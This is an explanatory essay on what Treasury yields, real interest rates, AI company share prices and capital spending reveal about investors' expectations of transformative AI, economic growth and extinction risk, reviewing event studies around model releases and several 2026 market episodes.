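These windows overlap heavily. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later, so almost every day in one window is also in the other. On average, each trading day falls into more than two of the longer windows. Andrews and Farboodi therefore treat each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. For a day three days after one release and ten days before another, they add the typical effect three days after a release to the typical effect ten days before one. The method works fully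 only if all releases affect yields in the same way, and they call it an imperfect solution.

Two tests were used to judge whether the movements were larger than chance would produce. One was a permutation test, which measured the yields again around 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates in each calendar year as the real releases. If 100 of the 5,000 sets gave a fall at least as large as the real one, the share would be 2%, which would be doubled to 4% because a large rise would also have counted as a finding.

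A company may hurry out a model when a rival launches one, and randomly chosen dates don't reflect this. For the time-shift test, Andrews and Farboodi kept the real release dates and shifted the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. If releases have no effect, yields should fall about as much around those dates in the shifted data as in the unshifted data. The test needs 199 trading days of data after the last release it covers, so it includes only 22 of the 30 dates.

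### Falling yields around good news

At some maturities, yields fell by more than 10 basis points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks after a new AI model was released. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell as well as those on ordinary bonds, so lower expected inflation can't fully explain the fall.

Andrews and Farboodi used Metaculus forecasts to classify each release as good or bad news about the speed of AI progress. The forecasts were for when a single AI system will be able to convince hostile questioners that it is human, show general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests. Andrews and Farboodi compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after it. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases, which they counted as good news, and later around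 13, which they counted as bad news.

The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if releases had no effect on yields. The figures account for Andrews and Farboodi testing many bonds at once.

| Releases | Permutation test, 15 days | Permutation test, 30 days | Time-shift test, 15 days | Time-shift test, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
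| 17 with good news | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 with bad news | 97.6% | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |

The evidence that yields fall around good news is fairly strong over 15 days and weaker over 30. Andrews and Farboodi point out that doubling the smaller of the two windows' p-values gives a single p-value for both. For the permutation test, this is 7.8% for all releases and 1.4% for those with good news.

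Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and by how far yields moved, then compared the two rankings, because a clear result in one group and an unclear one in another doesn't prove that the groups differ. A correlation of 1 would mean that the rankings were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. For ten-year inflation-linked bonds, the correlation was 0.61 over 15 days, so yields tended to fall more after releases that led forecasters to bring their dates forward more. Over 30 days the correlation was only 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

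### From yields to beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi estimated what investors had learned using the Ramsey rule in the form r = ρ + h + σg, where h covers post-scarcity as well as extinction.

They applied it to forward rates, the yearly returns that investors can lock in today for lending money at a later date. If the ten-year yield is 1.5% and the twenty-year yield is 2%, the forward rate for the second decade is about 2.5%. Andrews and Farboodi used inflation-linked forward rates that start in year ten, because they assumed that AI's lasting effect on growth would have begun by then. Around the average release, these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates. So

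change in h + σ × change in g = −0.098 points.

If investors changed only their estimate of h, that estimate fell by 0.098 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.902% a year. If they changed only their forecast of annual growth, and σ is 2, they lowered it by 0.098 / 2 = 0.049 percentage points.

Investors might instead have become less certain about growth. In the model, such uncertainty builds up over time, so it would lower forward rates more for distant years than for nearer ones. Forward rates fell by nearly the same amount across all years, so Andrews and Farboodi concluded that uncertainty explained little of the fall.

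All of this rests on strong assumptions. One typical investor must represent everybody, and people must be able to insure against any risk. Investors must also believe that the date of extinction or post-scarcity is unrelated to how much AI raises growth, which Andrews and Farboodi themselves doubt, since a more powerful AI might affect both. And influences on yields other than AI must have changed by about the same amount around releases as at other times.

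Adding up the falls across releases gives an implausible total. Thirty falls of 0.098 points would lower h by about 2.9 points, so h must have started at 2.9% a year or more. That implies at least a 59% chance of extinction or post-scarcity over thirty years. But long-term real yields were only 1.6% at the end of 2022, so impatience and growth together would have had to contribute about −1.3%. The total is probably too high, because overlapping windows count some falls more than once. Even half of it would mean that investors initially saw a 36% chance over thirty years. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that their estimates may seem surprisingly large and that this is a reason to look for other explanations.

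### What changed between versions

In *Pricing Transformative AI*, the first version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) used 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, including some by the Chinese company DeepSeek. They estimated that yields fell 0.132 points per release and suggested that new models "may have fueled pessimism" about AI's effect on growth. In September 2025 they raised the estimate to 0.208 points because they had mistakenly calculated the first figure from a longer sample. Both estimates came from ordinary Treasury bonds, whose yields also fall when investors expect less inflation. The 2026 figure of 0.098 comes from inflation-linked bonds, so the drop from 0.208 doesn't mean investors reacted half as much.

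The September version used Metaculus only as supporting evidence. Forecast dates for a weaker form of general AI had moved earlier around releases, but those for the more demanding form showed no clear change. The 2026 version uses forecasts for the more demanding form to sort releases into good and bad news.

Andrews and Farboodi also became more cautious in their interpretation. A post on Marginal Revolution answered "No" to the title question of their September paper, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, although they had written that investors take the possibility seriously. That October, *What Does the Market Really Think About AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) presented market prices to general readers as evidence of what people with "skin in the game" believe. By July 2026 they listed several theories for why yields could fall even if investors expected faster growth, and wrote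 that choosing between them was "beyond what our data can support".

### Open and closed models

All the flagship models in the main 2026 sample are closed. The company keeps a closed model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and lets people use the model only through its own service. Anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with 24 closed and 23 open releases and 15-day windows. Thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. When he combined the two, the effect was close to zero. Inflation-linked yields moved less, falling by 7 to 10 basis points around closed releases and rising by 7 to 9 around open ones.

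Open models are usually less capable, and many come from China, so Björkegren checked whether something other than openness explained the difference. He split the releases by the model's ability and by how far it lagged the best one available, and split the open models by country, but none of these consistently explained the difference. The direction of the Metaculus forecasts didn't either, which conflicts with the 2026 study's main split. The samples differ, since half of his releases are open. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, bringing it to 44 dates, yields still fell around good news, but the result was less certain.

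Björkegren tried five ways of dividing the releases, so there was about a 5% chance that at least one would pass a 1% significance test by luck. The evidence that yields rise around open releases is also weaker than the evidence that they fall around closed ones, because in some tests he could barely distinguish the rise from the general trend in yields.

If both movements are real, changes in beliefs about growth or extinction don't easily explain them. Some people think open models are more dangerous because users can remove their safeguards, and investors who agreed might demand higher yields after an open release. But it is hard to see why an impressive closed model would make the same investors think extinction less likely. Björkegren suggests instead that open models let many more companies build their own AI systems. Those companies might borrow to do so, which would raise yields even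 if no one's beliefs about growth or extinction changed.

### Whether the releases caused the falls

Counting only the days on which companies released models avoids overlapping windows. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the fund manager PIMCO, does this for 43 release days since January 2023, using the real interest rate for a five-year period that starts in five years. That rate fell by about one percentage point over those days combined but rose by about one point over the whole period. It therefore rose by about two points on the other days, when investors were also learning about AI. Even if releases lower yields, AI news as a whole may not. PIMCO reports no test of whether chance could have produced the pattern.

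Yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, and leaks explain only part of this early fall. METR's early access began one week ahead, and Björkegren notes that a prediction market on which week GPT-5 would launch began to move only four days before the launch. But rumours about a model's abilities can circulate for months, and news that leaked before the window opened would make the measured effect too small. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* reports that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days around 17 releases, and by 6.6 in a three-day window. The three-day fall is easier to attribute to the model than a gradual one that begins weeks earlier.

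To account for other news, Andrews and Farboodi controlled for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. They also drew their random comparison dates from days with events that often move bond markets, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, and Treasury auctions. Long-term yields still fell unusually far around good-news releases. Leaving out any single date made little difference, but leaving out certain sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant. This is not surprising with so few events, but it means the finding depends on a handful of dates.

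Other results are odd if releases bring important news. The share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for several of the companies, mostly moved no more around releases than around random dates. In the 2025 versions, yields didn't move further than usual around releases, but they moved down more often than usual. Andrews and Farboodi had expected large moves in both directions.

Andrews and Farboodi also found it puzzling that yields fell on good news but didn't rise on bad news. If investors had been expecting steady progress, a disappointing model should have reversed part of the earlier fall. They suggest that the "bad" releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and 0.5 around the others. But that probability had passed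 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, so the comparison depends almost entirely on releases in 2022 and 2023.

If nearly every release was good news, AI progress must have surprised investors in the same direction for three years. That is possible, since AI did improve faster than many people expected. But investors who noticed the pattern could have bought long-term bonds before each expected launch, which would have lowered yields earlier and weakened the pattern.

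### Which belief changed

Investors probably learn something around the release of closed models that makes them more willing to hold long-term government bonds, but it is much less clear what they learn. PIMCO estimates that about half of the fall in yields comes from a smaller term premium, the extra return that investors want for locking up their money for a long time. Investors might accept a smaller premium because AI makes them fear for their incomes or because it makes government debt look safer. Neither reason would mean that they expect slower growth.

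Fear of a disaster that people survive could also explain the fall in rates, and a small increase in that fear would be enough. With σ at 2, if a release raised the yearly chance of a disaster that halves everyone's spending by 0.033 percentage points, or about 1 in 3,000, forward rates would fall by 0.098 points. They would fall equally at every horizon, so the check for uncertainty about growth wouldn't detect this effect.

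Investors' fear of extinction may even have risen. If a release added 0.1 percentage points to h and lowered expected annual growth by 0.1 points, forward rates would fall by 0.1 points with σ at 2, almost exactly what Andrews and Farboodi observed. Their comparison of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds can't rule this out, because h cancels out. The effect of greater fear on yields could also be too small to see. If a release raised investors' estimate of the chance of extinction within thirty years by a full percentage point, that would add only about 3 basis points to the thirty-year yield. If other factors lowered the yield by 13 basis points, it would still fall by about 10.

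## Why real interest rates rose between 2022 and 2026

Yields tended to fall around the release of closed AI models, but they rose substantially over the whole period. That weakens the 2023 argument, whose second step is that long-term real rates are low. When Chow and colleagues wrote, ten-year and thirty-year US inflation-linked bonds both yielded 1.6%. On 2 December 2026, they yielded 2.91% and 3.28%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Selected Interest Rates* (2026).

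### The path of yields

| Date | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | −0.69% | −0.14% |
| November 2022 | 1.52% | 1.60% |
| October 2023 | 2.41% | 2.48% |
| September 2024 | 1.62% | 1.93% |
| May 2026 | 2.04% | 2.73% |
| 2 December 2026 | 2.91% | 3.28% |

All rows except the last are monthly averages from FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data site. The series are *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* and *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity*. The ten-year figure for May 2026 comes from ALFRED's series of the same name.

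About half of the rise in the thirty-year yield came before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Christensen and Rudebusch think the launch first gave many investors reason to consider how generative AI might affect the economy. If so, beliefs about AI can explain little of the rise during 2022.

A good explanation has to fit two later periods in which yields rose differently. Between September 2024 and May 2026 the ten-year yield rose by 0.4 percentage points and the thirty-year yield by 0.8. These figures imply that the return on lending for twenty years, starting ten years ahead, rose from about 2.1% to 3.1%, so investors mainly wanted a higher return for lending in the distant future. After May 2026 the ten-year yield rose more than the thirty-year yield, by 0.9 points compared with 0.55.

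### Inflation and the Federal Reserve

Journalists covering the bond market in September 2026 mostly blamed inflation. *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the yield on ordinary thirty-year Treasury bonds had reached its highest level since 2004 after a very strong early report on the economy. CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* pointed to the prospect that the Fed would have to raise its rate.

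Writing on the same day as Phillips, the economist Menzie Chinn found in *Is It Real?* (2026) that most of the rise in ten-year yields since February was in real yields, which are the yields on inflation-linked bonds. Higher expected inflation alone would have raised ordinary yields but not real ones. Over the year to 2 December, the ten-year real yield rose by 1.06 points and the ordinary yield by 0.96, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), so the inflation rate implied by the gap between them fell slightly, to about 2.2%.

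Inflation could still be the cause. If investors trust the Fed to act, a run of bad inflation reports raises the real short-term rate they expect in the near term but doesn't change their long-term inflation forecast. On 4 December EconoTimes put the odds of a rate rise that month at 92.6%. The two-year yield had also risen more than the ten-year yield over the previous year, as one would expect if investors foresaw a few years of tighter policy.

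This explanation fits the months after May 2026 well, but not the twenty months before. Raising central bank rates for two or three years has little effect on the interest people charge to lend between 2036 and 2056.

### Borrowing by companies and governments

In August 2026, when the thirty-year real yield was about 3%, Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that investors saw heavy borrowing by AI companies as a leading cause of the rise in yields. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds since January, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. When companies offer savers many more bonds, the US government has to pay higher interest to sell its own. Vivek Paul of the BlackRock Investment Institute described a competition for capital with few recent precedents.

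Yasmin (2026), in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, put total US corporate bond issuance at $1.68 trillion by late August, nearly 27% more than in the same period of 2025. AI companies accounted for at least $110 billion of the increase of about $360 billion.

Two economists at the Minneapolis Fed were more sceptical. In *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), Alisdair McKay observed that the five largest builders of AI data centres might be spending nearly $1 trillion a year by 2027, yet private investment had stayed at roughly the same share of the American economy since 2018. Homebuilding had fallen as data centre construction grew.

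This doesn't rule out AI as a cause, however. If companies want to borrow much more and households don't want to save more, the interest rate has to rise until others borrow less. Home builders are particularly sensitive to interest rates, so housing investment would fall whether AI or the Fed caused the rise.

Robin Brooks, an economist who writes a newsletter on bond markets, argues instead that rates rose because investors want extra compensation for public debt that is growing out of control. The federal deficit was heading for about 6% of GDP in 2026, or $1.9 trillion, several times what AI companies were borrowing. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), Brooks adds that companies as a whole were nowhere near as deep in deficit as in the technology bubble of the early 2000s.

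Worry about public debt would raise long-term yields most, which fits what happened before May 2026. Real yields in Britain and Germany had also reached their highest levels in more than a decade by August. France was running a deficit of 5% and Britain one of 4%, and a fund manager at Mirabaud told Robertson that defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more in Europe than AI did.

### Faster growth from AI

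A third group thinks yields rose because investors expect AI to make the economy more productive. Jacob Manoukian, an investment strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank whom Yasmin quotes, suggested that bond investors may already be expecting investment in AI to raise productivity. He offered this as a neglected explanation, in addition to inflation and debt.

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, explained why AI could raise real interest rates in a February 2026 speech that Christensen and Rudebusch quote. He expected businesses to borrow more to use the technology, and households to save less because they would expect higher wages. He had already raised his estimate of the long-run real rate modestly for this reason. His reasoning about households is the same as in the 2023 argument, but he assumes a small rise in growth rather than a jump to 30%.

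Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that AI lowers production costs and so holds inflation down, which lets the Fed keep interest rates lower for some time.

Under the Ramsey rule with σ at 1, investors would have to expect growth to be 1.7 points faster to explain the 1.7-point rise in real rates. That would almost double the 1.5% to 2% growth that Robertson's sources gave for the United States in August. With σ at 0.53, the average that Chow and colleagues found in forecasters' data, expected growth would have to be 3.2 points faster. Few economists forecast growth close to either level, so expected growth probably explains at most a fraction of the rise.

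Americans' saving rate has been falling since AI became a household topic and is now near a record low. This fits Barr's argument, since the theory predicts that people who expect either riches or extinction will save less, but McKay and his colleague Cristina Arellano doubt that families reason this way. McKay's simpler explanation is that AI has already made some people richer, and people spend about 3 cents more a year for each extra dollar their shares are worth. The S&P 500 index of large American companies rose 80% between ChatGPT's launch and late July 2026, which by his estimate adds spending worth between 0.5% and 1% of GDP each year. The richest tenth of households own almost 90% of the shares.

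### Adding up three-day windows

Christensen and Rudebusch tried to decide between these explanations using the dates when news arrived. They estimated r*, here the average short-term real rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead. Yields also include premiums for risk and for difficulty in trading, so they used four models that each try to remove one or both premiums. From its low point in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025, r* rose by 0.96 to 1.47 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 1.16 on average.

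The method adds up the changes in r* on the day before each piece of news, the day itself and the day after. If r* fell 2 basis points the day before, fell 3 on the day and rose 1 the day after, that piece of news contributes −4 basis points. The total for all the news is how far r* would have moved if it had changed only on those days. Sebastian Hillenbrand had used the method to show that nearly all of the fall in long-term yields between 1989 and 2021 took place in the three-day windows around Fed meetings.

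Christensen and Rudebusch applied it to 52 pieces of news about the federal budget, 26 dates on which companies released AI models, and the Fed's meetings.

| Change in r* from its low point | Range across the four models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +96 to +147 basis points | +116 |
| Around budget news | +17 to +34 | +23 |
| Around AI model releases | −23 to −35 | −28 |
| Around Fed meetings | −6 to −39 | −23 |

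Budget news accounts for about a fifth of the rise. That share may be too high, because Christensen and Rudebusch deliberately included many events, and the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Around AI releases and Fed meetings, r* fell. Unless the event windows overlap a lot, r* must have risen by about 1.4 percentage points on the remaining days, and Christensen and Rudebusch can't say why.

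The falls around AI releases agree with the earlier studies, which used much longer windows or ordinary yields. The ten-year inflation-linked yield fell by an average of 1.29 basis points a day over the 75 days in the AI windows, or nearly a full percentage point in total, while r* fell by roughly a quarter of a point. Most of the fall in yields therefore came from lower premiums or lower expected rates over the next few years, and only a minor part came from a lower long-run rate. The evidence that the long-run rate fell because of the releases is borderline, since falls in r* this large would occur by chance roughly 5% to 10% of the time if releases had no effect.

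Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge several weaknesses. The models' estimates of r* differ by about a percentage point, the choice of events may be wrong, and investors may learn about AI gradually, through company earnings, rumours and seeing people use it. They defend short windows by arguing that investors with money at stake should react fast and that longer windows let in unrelated news. But Andrews and Farboodi found that yields begin to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release, which a three-day window misses.

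A more basic limitation is that the study covers only model releases, which are news about what AI can do. It includes no news about how much money AI companies want, such as a bond sale by Meta or a new plan for data centres, so it has little bearing on the theory that AI borrowing raised rates. Whatever their effect, the releases also could not explain most of the increase in r*, because it took place mainly between 2021 and 2023 and only seven of the 26 releases came before 2024. The data end on 30 September 2025, so they miss the rise of about one percentage point in ten-year real yields over the following year or so.

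Estimates of r* have risen in many countries, so Christensen and Rudebusch suggest that the cause may be global. They offer three possible explanations but test none of them. Asian exporters and oil producers may be buying fewer Western bonds as trade and finance fragment. After the burst of inflation that followed the pandemic, savers may want more compensation for the risk of another. The cost of moving to a low-carbon economy may also play a part.

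### The share sell-offs of October and November 2026

Sharp falls in AI companies' shares offer another test. If optimism about AI or borrowing by AI companies had raised yields, yields should have fallen when those companies had bad news.

Bad news about AI companies pulled Treasury yields down twice in October. On 8 October, it emerged that OpenAI had given investors a revenue forecast $20 billion below what the market expected. Technology shares dropped and Treasury yields fell from their morning highs. Six days later, a high inflation figure pushed yields up, until alarm over CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, pulled them down again. Cailian Press (财联社, 2026), in *本月第二次，AI领域上演“砸塌美债收益率”式大跌*, reported that CoreWeave's shares fell more than 15% that day and that the yield on its bonds maturing in 2032 passed 15%. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate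 bond market*, described the company as something of an early warning sign for investment in AI.

On 15 October the ten-year Treasury yield dropped another 9 basis points to 5.10%, despite two inflation reports that would normally have raised it. The economist Ed Yardeni thought investors had become less confident that the AI building boom could last, and had lowered their growth forecasts (*AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, 2026). Cailian Press described a view spreading on Wall Street that debt and inflation would fall when the boom ended. The yield fell from 5.365% on 7 October to about 4.93% by 30 October, the day Intel lost 28.6% of its value, according to the newsletter writer Waters (*The AI Collapse Is Here*, 2026).

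November's sell-off went differently. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% after midterm elections in which voters backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, put the loss at $3 trillion and attributed it to fear that newly elected governors would pause construction. Brooks called the week a "natural experiment". Fewer data centres should mean less borrowing, yet the yield on ten-year lending that starts in ten years didn't fall. He concluded that deficits, not AI, had raised long-term yields.

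One week is weak evidence for that. The jobs report on the Friday showed 165,000 new jobs against a forecast of 70,000, and news like that usually raises yields. Brooks allowed for this by showing that the two-year yield rose a little more than it normally does after such a surprise, but the dispute is about distant yields. He also has to explain why yields fell by more than 0.4 points in three weeks in October, as AI shares and bonds came under pressure. Because frightened shareholders often move money into government bonds, a fall in yields during a crash doesn't show that AI had raised them beforehand.

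The sell-offs are even less informative about transformative AI. Bad news for AI companies should lower yields if investors had been expecting an economic boom, if they had been worried about how much the companies would borrow, or if they had feared extinction and now thought dangerous AI was further off. A fall in yields therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. These were also movements in nominal yields, so part of them may reflect lower expected inflation.

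### Extinction as an explanation

The strategists Robertson quoted, from BlackRock, Barclays, Neuberger and elsewhere, talked about borrowing, deficits, central banks and growth. Neither they nor Manoukian and Brooks mentioned extinction. Christensen and Rudebusch cite Chow and colleagues' claim that a threat to humanity would raise real rates, but only in a footnote. To explain why yields fall around AI releases, they consider lower inflation, greater uncertainty and safer government debt.

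Horwich mentions that Americans talk about AI's "utopian-to-existential" possibilities at the dinner table, but reports that the two Minneapolis Fed economists doubt such talk changes how families save. Andrews and Farboodi treat extinction as a serious possibility in their model, but they use it to explain a fall in yields, as investors come to think that extinction or post-scarcity is less likely.

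This silence is only weak evidence that investors see no risk. Strategists write for clients who want to know what to buy, and fear of extinction doesn't lead to any obvious purchase. A moderate fear would also be easy to overlook. An extra percentage point on the chance of extinction within thirty years adds about 3 basis points to the thirty-year yield, which rose by 10 basis points in the two trading days to 2 December 2026.

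### What kind of rise would be evidence

The 2023 model can convert a rise in yields into a probability of transformative AI, but the result depends on the starting point. The thirty-year yield is about 1.7 points higher than at the end of 2022. If investors then saw no chance of transformative AI, and nothing else has changed, the model implies that they now see a chance of just under 30% within twenty years. The model gives a yield of 2.8% when nobody expects transformative AI, and the current yield is only half a point above that, which corresponds to a chance of about 10%. If the starting point is January 2022, the rise is 3.4 points, more than Cotra's dates would have added, and the model would put the chance at about 50%.

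The last figure is certainly too high, because it treats the effect of the Fed's fight against inflation in 2022 as a change in beliefs about AI. The other two have the same flaw to an unknown degree. Christensen and Rudebusch couldn't trace a rise of about one percentage point to its causes, so a rise of one or two points can't be strong evidence for any particular cause.

Comparing bonds of different maturities is more informative. If investors believed Cotra's dates, transformative AI would probably arrive after a ten-year bond had been repaid, so by the same calculation the ten-year yield should have risen by about 1.5 points and the thirty-year yield by 3. The actual rises were 1.3 and 1.7 points, so the thirty-year yield rose little more than half as much as predicted. If investors instead thought AI might transform the economy within a year or two, the ten-year yield would have risen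 several points more than the thirty-year yield.

A constant extinction hazard would raise both yields equally, and the actual rises were roughly equal. If extinction risk explained all of the increase, the hazard would be between 1.3% and 1.7% a year, or a 32% to 40% chance of extinction within thirty years. But both yields would also rise by similar amounts if savers wanted a higher return for reasons unrelated to extinction.

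A rise well outside past experience would be stronger evidence that markets expect transformative AI. Chow and colleagues found no inflation-linked yield above 5% in the data they collected. If thirty-year real yields went above that while inflation was low and central banks weren't tightening, the rise would be hard to explain by other causes. In the model, yields that high correspond to about a 50% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. The rise should also appear in every country with a sound government, because extinction or a worldwide boom would affect them all.

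The bonds of safe companies would provide a further check, because fear of extinction lowers the price of every bond with the same maturity by the same proportion. Fear that one company will default lowers only the price of that company's bonds. CoreWeave's bonds yielded 15%, about 10 points more than the government's, and that gap reflected investors' view of CoreWeave rather than fear of extinction.

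## What share prices can show about AI and extinction

Fear of extinction should lower share prices as well as bond prices. Yet investors have paid very high prices for AI companies, including Anthropic, which told prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The risk section of its filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Investors still bought $81.3 billion of the shares, and on 19 November 2026, the first day of trading, the price closed 17% above what they had paid (DMNews, 2026, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*).

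The price doesn't show that the buyers dismissed the warning, because someone who took it seriously could have paid the same amount. Many buyers probably never considered it. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the credit rating company S&P, said that whether a company might end civilisation isn't a question that comes up in meetings.

### How extinction risk lowers the value of a share

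A share's value depends only on the dividends that somebody will be alive to receive. At a discount rate of 5%, a share that pays $5 a year forever is worth $100. A 1% yearly chance of extinction has almost the same effect as raising the discount rate to 6%, so the price falls to 5 / 0.06, or about $83.

Investors who saw that risk would still pay $100 if they expected a dividend of $6 instead of $5, or expected the $5 to grow by 1% a year. Forecasts of AI profits differ by far more than that. The same news can also raise both expected profits and the perceived risk of extinction. Suppose a new model convinces investors that the firm will pay $7.50 a year and that AI has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The price rises from $100 to $125, even though investors now think extinction is more likely.

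Extinction risk matters more for companies that expect most of their profits in the distant future, as many AI companies do. If the $5 dividend is expected to grow by 3% a year, the share is worth $250, and a 1% yearly risk of extinction lowers it to $167. The price falls by a third, compared with a sixth without growth. But one more percentage point of expected growth would bring it back to $250.

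### Why Chow and colleagues preferred interest rates

In an appendix to their 2023 post, Chow and colleagues called it "futile" to try to read AI forecasts from share prices. Their main reason was that companies can profit from transformative AI only if it is aligned. In their model, hope of a boom and fear of extinction both raise interest rates, but they can push a share price in opposite directions.

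Shareholders might not get the profits even if AI is aligned. OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' returns, and a government might nationalise a company with such powerful technology. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios in 2026 that some shareholders worried that talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake. Chow and colleagues also pointed out that OpenAI was a private company, so no share index would reflect a belief that it was about to succeed. Anthropic's listing has since weakened that objection.

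A discussion under the appendix shows how hard it is to work out what a share should be worth. One commenter estimated that Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment in OpenAI should add $1 trillion, or about 60%, to Microsoft's value. When Microsoft announced the deal, its shares rose by about 1%. The commenter took this as a sign that the market was wrong and bought some. But another commenter noted that the estimate treated as yearly income a sum that Microsoft might receive over many years. Investors had also heard about the deal before the announcement.

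Chow and colleagues' last reason is that good news about aligned AI could lower share prices. Faster growth raises future dividends, but it also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. If dividends grow as fast as the economy, the Ramsey rule gives

price = dividend / (ρ + (σ − 1)g).

With ρ at 1% and σ at 2, a share that pays $5 is worth about $167 if growth is 2% and about $16 if growth is 30%. With σ at 1, growth doesn't affect the price, and with σ below 1, growth raises it. (The appendix states this condition the wrong way round.) Even if an AI company's dividends suddenly became ten times as large relative to other firms', its shares would be worth about $160 at 30% growth, slightly less than the $167 they were worth at 2% growth.

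Another commenter replied that comparing chip companies with the rest of the market removes the effect of interest rates on all shares. He noted that Nvidia's shares had risen by about 161% in under a year, as much as Chow and colleagues hoped to gain from a bet on interest rates. The comparison helps show whether investors expect AI companies to do unusually well, but it is much less useful for detecting fear of extinction, because that fear cancels out of the price ratio of two assets that pay out on the same dates.

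### Buying AI shares out of fear

An investor may also buy AI shares as insurance against losses from AI, and *Hedging the Singularity* quantifies this motive. In Chen's model, a "singularity" is a sudden jump in AI that makes the economy 50% richer but halves the share of it that goes to ordinary investors, so their spending falls by a quarter. The dividends of listed AI companies more than triple. The model's investors are cautious enough that a dollar is then worth about three times as much to them as before, so AI shares pay the most when investors most need the money.

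The table gives share prices in the model as a multiple of yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.8% | 0% | 21.2 | 12.3 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

If investors expect a 1% yearly chance of a singularity, AI shares are twice as expensive as others. If they also believe that a fifth of singularities would kill everyone, AI shares lose 23% of their value and other shares lose 10%. Prices would be almost the same if investors saw no extinction risk but put the yearly chance of a singularity at 0.8%, so no one could tell from prices alone which of the two they believed.

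The numbers are only illustrative. The model prices ordinary shares at 10 to 13 times dividends, while the S&P 500 traded at about 94 times dividends in May 2026. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline, and he says they had trouble with judgement and made minor mathematical errors. According to one proposition, investors might rationally pay to stop AI development even if they expect it to benefit society as a whole, but Chen admits that the proof works only if extinction is left out. If the idea is right, though, some people who own AI shares would prefer that nobody built the technology.

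### What AI companies' spending implies

Companies' investments also reveal their expectations. Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI would have to be for this spending to break even.

In the model, about a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year, so $155 billion a year was enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. Between 2024 and 2027 the companies will spend about $2.45 trillion, which would pay for replacing worn-out equipment and expanding the stock 2.7-fold. Companies in the model want equipment in proportion to its productivity, so the managers must believe that AI's productivity has also risen about 2.7-fold.

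Without another jump, AI adds about 5% to American GDP by 2030. With one more jump of the same size it adds 20%, and with two it adds 58%. Wachter and Wachter give these cases probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, because they assume a 50% chance of a jump in each of two years. The companies' spending therefore does not reveal the middle figure.

The managers may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic cables that companies laid in the late 1990s for customers who never came. They also acknowledge that each company may be spending as if it will win a race that they cannot all win. But a company protecting a monopoly would invest too little, so its spending would understate what it expects.

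None of this says much about extinction, since equipment that lasts about four years has to pay for itself quickly. In the model, a company needs AI equipment to earn about 40% of its cost each year, of which 25 points cover wear and 15 are the return that investors require. A 1% yearly chance of extinction raises the 40% to 41%, which would reduce the amount of equipment the company wants by only about 4%. Managers could take the danger quite seriously and still build almost as many data centres. (The only disasters in Wachter and Wachter's model are 15% falls in spending, which people survive.)

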